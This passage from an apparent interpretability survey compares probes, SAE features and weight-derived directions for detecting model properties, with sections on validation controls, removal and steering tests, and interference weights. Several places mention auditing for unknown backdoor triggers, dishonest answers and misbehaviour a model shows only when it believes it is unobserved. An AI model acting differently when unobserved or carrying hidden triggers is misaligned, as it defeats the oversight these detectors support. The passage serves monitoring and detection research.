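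When the share of positive texts in this benchmark dropped from half to 1%, F1 fell from 0.695 to 0.038 for PCA and from 0.702 to 0.239 for the SAE features. Rarity alone could explain both falls. For example, a detector that catches 56% of positives and wrongly flags 3.1% of negatives would score about the same as the SAE features in both settings. The gap between the two methods at 1% is more informative. PCA's scores are consistent with a false alarm rate of about 37%, roughly twelve times the 3.1% above. This difference hardly affects F1 on balanced data, where flagging every text already scores 0.67.

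So among methods that don't use labels, a learned dictionary seems much better than PCA for rare concepts. An F1 of 0.24 is still poor for a monitor. At the rates in this illustration, more than five in six alarms would be false, and the detector would miss 44% of the real cases.

The same pattern appears in steering, where an SAE dictionary contained useful directions but finding them took supervision. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the original benchmark results underrated SAEs. They used their own supervised pipeline to select and label features, and came close to the performance of LoRA, the benchmark's reference for fine-tuning.

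### One to ten positive examples

When a property is rare, negative examples are usually free, because almost any ordinary text will do. The formula for the difference of means shows how much they can help. With p positive and m negative examples, the squared length of the error is about

dσ²(1/p + 1/m).

With equal numbers of positives and negatives this is 2dσ²/p, and with unlimited negatives it falls to dσ²/p. Extra negatives therefore help at most as much as doubling a balanced set. With eight positives, and σ = 1 and Δ = 4 as before, going from eight negatives to an unlimited supply raises accuracy from 60% to 64% in 4,096 dimensions and from 89% to 93% in 100 dimensions.

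Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared probes trained on one to ten positives and many negatives with probes trained on equal numbers of each class. They tested this on spotting spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 negatives, and on spotting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negatives.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUC from extra negatives | Change in share caught at 1% false alarms |
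|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonesty | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonesty | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

These are averages over the five probe designs with the highest AUC, and identifying those designs requires labels. The layer was fixed in advance, so choosing it used none of the scarce positive examples, although the layer for the spam task came from earlier work with far more data. In a series of Qwen3 models, larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though not at every increase in size.

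The extra negatives did not clearly help on spam text messages, a different kind of spam. With one to ten positives, AUC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Ordinary text can also be too easy a contrast, which adding more random negatives would not fix. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a dataset of politicians' names and random tokens cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for people in general, since few random tokens refer to a person.

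Probes did less well in Anthropic's few-shot comparison in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The researchers took seven concepts for which steering with an SAE feature had worked and one or two examples had been enough to find the feature. They used those examples to build a difference-of-means vector at the model's middle layer, then tuned its strength by hand. The vector steered about as well as the SAE feature for gender bias and agreement. Only the SAE feature worked for secrecy, flattery, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

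This is roughly what the theory predicts for one pair of examples. Even in the 100-dimension case, the direction's cosine similarity with the true one would be only about 0.27, so 93% of its squared length would be noise. Pairs that differ only in the concept should do better than randomly chosen examples, and the researchers tried to write such pairs. The comparison also favoured SAEs, because the SAE feature had already succeeded on all seven concepts. The researchers note that most applications allow more than one pair, and that other methods might then do as well or better.

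### A class name as the direction

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* proposes a way to get a direction without labelled examples. For "France", the method runs the word "France" through the model and uses the resulting hidden state as the direction.

The argument starts from the matrices that read the residual stream. Suppose a later part of the model recovers a feature from the hidden state h(c) in context c by applying a matrix W and then a fixed set of weights φ. The value it recovers is

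o(c) = φᵀWh(c) = w · h(c), with w = Wᵀφ.

Because the vector w does not depend on the context, two contexts with the same value of the feature can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The paper calls this the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem and concludes that whatever the model communicates about the feature lies in a subspace that is the same for every context. Under a second theorem, the Self-Reference Property, the hidden state of a word points along the direction of the feature that the word names.

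The first theorem follows easily once the feature is assumed to be linearly readable. The second requires a much stronger assumption, that a word's hidden state consists mainly of the feature the word names, with only a small remainder. If w = (1, 0) and the hidden state for "France" is (1, 3), the model reads exactly the right value, but the state's cosine similarity with w is only 0.32 because its larger component is orthogonal to w. Whether real hidden states satisfy the second theorem's assumption has to be tested empirically.

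In practice, the method subtracts the average over all the class names, which removes what they share, such as being a country. If h_k is the hidden state for class k and h̄ is the average, the direction is

d_k = (h_k − h̄) / ‖h_k − h̄‖,

and a new text goes to the class whose direction gives the largest dot product. With two classes, h̄ is the midpoint, so the directions are plus and minus the normalised difference between the two names' hidden states. That is a difference of means with one example per class, where the example is the name itself. No one has to label anything because a name comes with its label.

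There are eight tasks, each with four to six classes. The texts never mention the class, as in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". A variant uses only the class names to train a small linear map to push the classes' directions further apart. The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaMA3-8B and, for comparison, the accuracy of the answers the model itself chooses.

| Task | Guessing | Class-name directions | With the trained map | Model's own answer |
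|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 16.7 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 99.7 |
| Countries | 20.0 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Cartoon characters | 16.7 | 54.5 | 61.3 | 42.0 |
| Authors | 16.7 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 68.8 |
| Languages | 16.7 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 94.0 |
| Emotions | 16.7 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 68.4 |
| Fruits | 25.0 | 59.4 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| Companies | 25.0 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

All eight scores are far above guessing, but the model's own answer was more accurate than the plain class-name directions on five of the eight tasks. Asking the model also requires no labels, so any such method should have to outperform it on concepts that a single word can name.

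The paper leaves trained probes out of this table because of their "tendency to overfit". The comparison needs to show how badly they overfit at each number of labels, so we can't tell from these results how many labels a class name can replace. Each score also comes from the best single attention head, out of 1,024 in LLaMA3-8B. Finding that head requires labelled texts, and picking the best of many raises the score. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and if their predictions were random, the best head would be expected to reach about 33% on the fruit task. The reported figure is 33.9%. The LLaMA scores are too high to be explained by luck alone.

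The number of heads that show the effect is a better sign that it is general. On four of the tasks, between 86% and 98% of heads in LLaMA3-8B had a class-name state more similar to texts of its own class than to texts of other classes.

The method gets its directions without labels, by running the class names through the network and recording activations. This makes it closer to a very small probe than to taking singular vectors of the weights. Because it uses hardly any data, it competes with weight-based methods more strongly than a conventional probe does, at least for properties that have a name. It has no obvious use for finding an unknown backdoor trigger.

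### Cheap labels and reusable probes

The best argument for staying with probes is that labels have become very cheap. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 144 examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept. In 4,096 dimensions, a good weight-derived direction might save a few hundred labels, worth only a few cents at that price. Computing and interpreting a list of singular vectors could easily cost more.

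Synthetic examples are only a limited substitute for real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on one to ten real ones. For the five best probe designs, doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Increasing the positives 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were near copies, and the probes seemed to pick up the language model's style.

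Someone also has to be able to describe the property. A language model can write honest and dishonest answers on request, but it can't write a prompt containing a trigger that nobody knows. The same applies to misbehaviour that no one has thought of, or that a model shows only when its input suggests that it is unobserved. Tyagi and Heimersheim doubt that a model could produce varied examples of behaviour at the edge of its own abilities, or that anyone could check them. Labels that are easy to obtain therefore remove most of the reason to use weights for concepts that people can already describe, but not the reason to use them in audits.

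Researchers can also reuse one probe on several models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training set, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model made from the same base. The reasoning model had been fine-tuned on another model's worked answers.

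The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If rotation were the only change in the reasoning models, the old probes would have kept 82 to 86% of the separation between the classes. They kept 88 to 98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was into directions along which the prompts barely vary. On a second set of 2,474 prompts, which Tsatsos had not used for training, AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

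Transferring a probe to a new model saves little labelling when the labels don't depend on the model. Whether a prompt is harmful, for example, is the same for every model, so an auditor who has kept the labelled prompts can run them through the new model and train a new probe. Transfer does save labelling when the labels depend on the model's behaviour, as with dishonest answers, but Tsatsos did not test that case. A probe trained on a base model also can't be expected to find something that fine-tuning added later, whereas a weight difference is good at finding such changes.

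The transferred probes had partly learned to detect how harmful a prompt sounds, a weakness that came from their labels. On XSTest they beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On the second set this lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. A weight-derived direction could have the same weakness, but testing for it would require carefully labelled prompts like these.

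### Which method the evidence favours

| Regime | Method the evidence favours | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| No positive examples known | A comparison with the base model, through its weights or its outputs. Without a base model, the Jacobian lens, a class name or the model's own answer, if a word can name the property | Moderately for planted behaviours, weakly for others |
| One to ten positives | A probe or difference of means with many negatives and a few generated positives | Moderately on the two tasks that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested; no one has compared it with choosing from a weight-derived list |
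| Imbalanced data | An ordinary probe when at least 5% of examples are positive | Firmly against SAE features, from Kantamneni and colleagues; untested against weights, and open for much rarer properties |
| Shifted data | An ordinary probe, checked on prompts where the wording doesn't give away the label | Moderately against SAE features, on eight tasks; untested against weights |
| Plentiful labels | An ordinary probe | Firmly for detection |

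## Checks that a direction is one the model uses

A weight-derived direction, like a probe, can detect a property that the model never uses. Checking whether the model uses a direction requires running inputs through the model, so validation always takes some data, even if a researcher derived the direction without any.

### Four questions about fidelity

Fidelity covers four questions, and a direction can do well on one and badly on another.

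| Question | Measure | Control | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the direction, or the set it belongs to, reconstruct what the layer does? | Share of the layer's output it accounts for on real inputs, or the model's loss after the replacement | Equally many random directions; directions with similar singular values | A different computation can give the same output |
| Does its activity track the property on new inputs? | Accuracy or AUC on examples that played no part in choosing it | The same selection with shuffled labels | The model may not use the property, or the direction may track something that occurs with it |
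| Does changing it change behaviour as predicted? | Change in the model's answers after adding or removing it | Random directions of equal norm | Any large push changes the output, and removing one of two copies may change nothing |
| Does its description hold for new cases? | Share of the direction's effect that falls where the description applies | Fresh text, and the reverse of the description | A very broad description fits almost everything |

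Most of the experiments described so far answer only one or two of these questions. Gentile and colleagues tested reconstruction by rebuilding CLIP's attention heads from descriptions, and the concept swaps with the Jacobian lens tested intervention. Pearce and colleagues could directly check the labelling rule they recovered, because someone already knew the correct rule.

Random directions alone are too weak a control for reconstruction, since a matrix amplifies some directions much more than others. If two singular vectors v₁ and v₂ both have singular values near 5, the matrix also amplifies the mixture (v₁ + v₂)/√2 by about 5. Anyone who claims that v₁ stands for a particular concept should show that it does better than mixtures that the matrix amplifies about as much.

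### Tiled SVD and a test that nothing failed

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested reconstruction on seven kinds of weight matrix in each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. They cut each matrix into blocks of neighbouring columns, often 512 wide, and took the SVD of each block. To test the resulting directions, they ran Wikipedia text through the model and sampled 16,384 tokens. Their main measure was the average share of a layer's squared output that lies along a direction, minus the share along a random one.

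In the feed-forward output matrix of layer 12, this measure was 0.122 for the tiled directions, 0.015 for directions from the SVD of the whole matrix and 0.018 for single columns. In the last layer, tiled and whole-matrix directions both scored 0.013. Tiling seems to find directions that account for more of the output. However, the measure does not subtract the layer's average output, so a direction that is equally active on every input could also score well.

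All 182 combinations of matrix and layer passed the full set of checks, which Manvi and Tajreen describe as pre-registered, but some of the pass marks were very low. One check compared the effect of adding a direction with the effect predicted from the unembedding. A rank correlation of 0.05 or two shared tokens in the two top-20 lists was enough to pass. This check was compulsory only for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, and only from layer 6 onwards, so the other 142 combinations could pass the full set with no evidence about the model's output. Manvi and Tajreen justified exempting the early layers by citing the weak correlations they had found there.

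Two kinds of matrix, in their original form, failed some of the other checks. Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with versions adjusted using the model's activations, and these passed. So 52 of the 182 passes come from adjusted matrices and do not support directions taken from weights alone. The software also tried several settings for each matrix and kept the best passing result.

A pass is informative only if a bad direction would probably have failed. If every good direction passes, a pass multiplies the odds that a direction is good by 20 when 5% of bad directions also pass, but by only 1.05 when 95% do. The two original matrices failed, so the suite can reject something, but Manvi and Tajreen give no results for random directions on the output check. Random directions would probably pass it in the last layer, where little computation remains to change what the unembedding predicts. The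 correlations are more useful than the pass or fail result. They were about 0.91 and 0.75 in the last layer and mostly between 0.14 and 0.55 in the middle layers.

Even perfect reconstruction would leave the mechanism uncertain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a small logic network whose workings are known. Transcoders that span several layers can replace a chain of steps in this network with a sum of one-step connections that matches the network's behaviour.

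### Control tasks

Researchers have long worried that a probe's good score might reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe has to memorise each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

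On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe for parts of speech was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached its high accuracy on the real task largely by memorising words.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends control tasks, but they can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts scored 74% on random labels, although other tests suggested it was unusually selective. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations contain nothing that helps with random labels.

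A better control tests for a specific shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a chain of reasoning will let the model answer correctly. States from early in the chain lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The study shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

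A weight-derived direction has no training examples to memorise, but choosing it from a list risks overfitting the labels used to choose it. Suppose someone uses 20 labels to pick the best of 1,280 candidates that are no better than chance, allowing either sign. If the candidates' mistakes are independent, the best one has a 96% chance of getting at least 17 labels right and a 40% chance of getting at least 18. A score of 90% on those labels is therefore almost no evidence that the chosen direction is useful. The control is to repeat the whole search many times with shuffled labels and compare the winners' scores with the original score.

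Another check is to run the same method on networks with random weights and compare the scores, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. For a weight-derived direction, this would show how often the SVD and a language model produce a convincing description when the network has learned nothing. The paper notes that different kinds of randomisation test different things, so researchers should report which one they used.

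### Removal tests

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing it. For a direction v of unit length, the simplest removal is

h′ = h − (v·h)v,

which leaves the rest of the activation h unchanged. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until new classifiers did hardly better than always guessing the commonest class. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

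A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information changed BERT's word accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, removal lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for random directions. So the model represents phrase boundaries but hardly seems to use them at that point in the network. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance, although six is too few to rule out a relationship.

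Their method often removed far too much. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and compared the method with mean projection. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all the other classes to that class's average. BERT's word accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

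| Property removed | Original method | Equally many random directions | Mean projection | Equally many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those experiments can't show whether BERT uses those two properties. With mean projection, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points with this method, compared with more than 80 with the original. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its later layers, which restored accuracy almost completely.

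Removal can also make an important direction look useless if the model stores the same information elsewhere. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the language's identity. Removing a direction tests only whether the model can do without it, so testing whether the direction is enough to produce an effect requires adding it.

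### Probe directions that the model barely uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked SAE features by their alignment with the probe's direction, and then by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

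Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's reading. Tiwari and colleagues had chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so some difference was expected. On statements held out from the ranking, the difference was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The experiment shows that a probe's direction can mix features the model relies on with others that matter less, so high similarity to a probe is poor evidence that the model uses a direction.

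### Controls for steering

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will change its output, so steering experiments need random directions of the same length for comparison. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe's direction to steer OLMo's stories towards or away from social events. A random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. At the lower strength, the probe's direction raised the share by 23.7 points when steering towards social events and lowered it by 17.8 when steering away, both relative to the random direction, so it had an effect of its own. But a single random direction can't show how much the effects of random directions vary. If the tested direction were no better than random, it would beat 19 random directions only one time in 20.

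Random directions are an easy control to beat, because in a large space they are nearly perpendicular to the direction being tested. Researchers can instead rebuild the direction from the same contrasting pairs after randomly choosing which member of each pair counts as positive. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that a quarter of the directions from one such control still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, and that their effects closely followed this similarity. Because these controls partly share the original direction, they can make a good direction look unremarkable. With only ten pairs, 11% of random assignments leave at least eight pairs facing the same way, so researchers should report how similar their controls are to the direction they are testing.

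Steering results can also depend on how the answers are encoded. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering against five random directions under several answer encodings. The average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original encoding and about zero when the encoding was reversed. A direction that seems to control a behaviour may therefore partly control which answer symbol the model picks.

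In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used stricter controls on seven behaviours in four models. Raj chose a layer and strength for each behaviour and fixed these choices before testing them on new data. The steering directions clearly beat random directions of equal length, directions built from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated outputs by the same amount.

Side effects were harder to control than the behaviours themselves. Raj first chose settings meant to keep losses on three general benchmarks within one percentage point. Only 37.5% of these settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit on new data. With a three-point limit, 72.7% did. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks. The cosine similarity between two behaviours' directions only modestly predicted whether steering one would affect the other.

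### Interference weights

Some of the strongest connections in a network may exist only because the network has more features than dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. If they are evenly spread unit vectors, each pair has a dot product of −0.5. When a network stores three features this way, anything that reads the first also picks up −0.5 times each of the others. These connections are called interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

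In an Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied the model's matrices together to compute a "virtual weight" for each direct connection between things a person can read, such as an input token and an output token. The model's vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives about 16.8 million token-to-token connections. Two matrices with 2.1 million entries in total determine all of these weights, so training cannot set each one separately. Adding positions, attention and transcoder features brought the total to 331 million virtual weights.

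The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" is to the output token "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone ranking the connections from "IN" by strength would put this one first and might invent a reason for it, such as that it completes a word.

Turner and colleagues gave each connection two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the connection changes the model's predictions. For a weight w that leads to an output token, it is

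½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activity of the source, p is the probability the model gives the token, and E is the average over text. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of about 0.1. The smaller weight matters about 130 times as much. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the connection is removed, so a harmful connection has a negative score.

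The connection from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness instead of size brought up sensible upper-case endings such as "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". Across the model, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The most effective connections were nearly all helpful, but those in the middle range of effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

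The largest weights were helpful for a Chinese-text feature, where they pointed to parts of Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to line breaks, however, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text, and attention cancelled them with an almost exactly opposite signal. The weights that mattered were negative ones that stopped the feature from responding to other kinds of blank space.

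These results are a serious problem for reading weights without data, because the usual word lists rank tokens by this kind of raw connection. Both scores depend on facts the weights don't contain, such as how often a source is active and which tokens are plausible then. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to measure effectiveness and about a billion for many of the helpfulness scores. Checking a single direction on common text would probably take far fewer tokens. Larger models have more room but also more features to store, so it is unclear how much interference they have.

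Filtering by effectiveness has the same drawback as covariance weighting, because on ordinary text a connection that responds only to a backdoor trigger would look just like interference.

Removing interference would not be enough to make this small model easy to read. Nearly half of a random sample of connections were helpful on average, which suggests there are more helpful connections than parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues think the most promising way to reduce that number is to find better units than tokens and transcoder features.

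### Descriptions that predict new cases

A description is more convincing if it predicts something nobody has observed yet. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, give a good example from models designed to be readable. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. To study a simple task, they removed as much of the model as possible without losing performance on that task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss.

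One circuit determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. If this description is right, a long list should dilute the signal, since two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on long nested lists, and that extra opening brackets in a comment could make it close a flat list twice. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

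Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones, and a readable circuit can still be wrong. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) applied the same kind of pruning to a nonsense task in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with around ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". On another task, many pruned circuits failed completely on a type of sentence that the full model got right 81% of the time. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not necessarily the sparse training. Like a control task for a probe, the nonsense task measures how readily the method produces an accurate circuit when the model has no real one for the task.

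Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested descriptions of single weights. They set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If L₀ is the normal loss, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, then

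recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

They also calculated recovery with the weight restored only where the rule did *not* apply, and called this the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves a rise of 0.0002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and it could apply to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes a rule that applies to all text, which would otherwise pass with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

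After choosing the best rule for each weight, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested it on text that the language model had not seen.

| Model | Nonzero weights passing one check on new text | Passing a stricter check on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

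The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives only the less strict result, 17 to 35% for sparse models against 5 to 9% for ordinary ones. The stricter check makes the sparse models look less interpretable but widens their relative lead. Most of the passes in ordinary models depended on which sample of text the researchers used. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the percentages by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the models.

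A passing rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does. The rules also covered only nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning could fail the test even if its role is simple. The low rates for ordinary models are a reason not to interpret their weights individually, but they do not rule out interpretable directions that combine many weights. The same test would work for a direction as long as someone can turn its description into a rule. It needs text but no labels.

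### What to do with 20 labels

Suppose someone has a weight-derived direction and 20 labelled examples, ten positive and ten negative. Labels are scarcest, so the checks that don't need them should come first. Only the first step needs no inputs.

1. **Read the weights.** Write down what the direction should detect and what adding or removing it should do. Compare the description with descriptions of random directions and of mixtures with similar singular values. If they look equally convincing, the description is worthless.
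2. **Run ordinary text.** A few thousand tokens are enough to see whether the direction's activity varies and whether the highest-scoring passages fit the description. Low activity is a reason to reject a direction for a common property, but not one for a possible backdoor.
3. **Change the direction.** Add it and remove it on unlabelled prompts, and do the same with 19 random directions of equal length. Check the predicted effect and also some unrelated abilities.
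4. **Test the description.** On fresh text, remove the direction everywhere except where the description applies, then do the reverse.
5. **Use the labels.** Spend four on the sign and a rough threshold, and the other 16 on a single test of the final choice.

Four labels are usually enough to set the direction's sign. If the noise is normal, as assumed earlier, a direction that can classify 84% of examples correctly has class averages two standard deviations apart. Two positives and two negatives then give the right sign about 98% of the time. If steering has already determined the sign, the test can use these labels too.

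A useless direction gets at least 12 of 16 test examples right by luck 3.8% of the time. A direction that is 84% accurate at the chosen threshold reaches 12 about 90% of the time, so 12 is a reasonable pass mark. If five candidates survive the earlier steps, the pass mark should rise to 13 to keep the chance that any of them passes by luck at about 5%. Testing all 1,280 candidates on these labels would bring back the selection problem.

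The negative examples should be near misses. If a direction supposedly detects politicians' names, for example, they should be political passages that name no politician. With eight near misses as negatives, a direction that actually detects all political content will get only the eight positives right and clearly fail the test. If four of the negatives are unrelated text instead, it will get 12 of the 16 examples right and pass.

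Sixteen labels can show that a direction does better than chance, but they measure its accuracy only roughly. A score of 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 54 to 96%, which is far too wide a range to show that the direction beats a probe. One can also compute a difference-of-means direction from the same 20 examples and test it by leaving out one example at a time. If that direction does about as well, there is little reason to prefer the weight-derived one for detecting the property.
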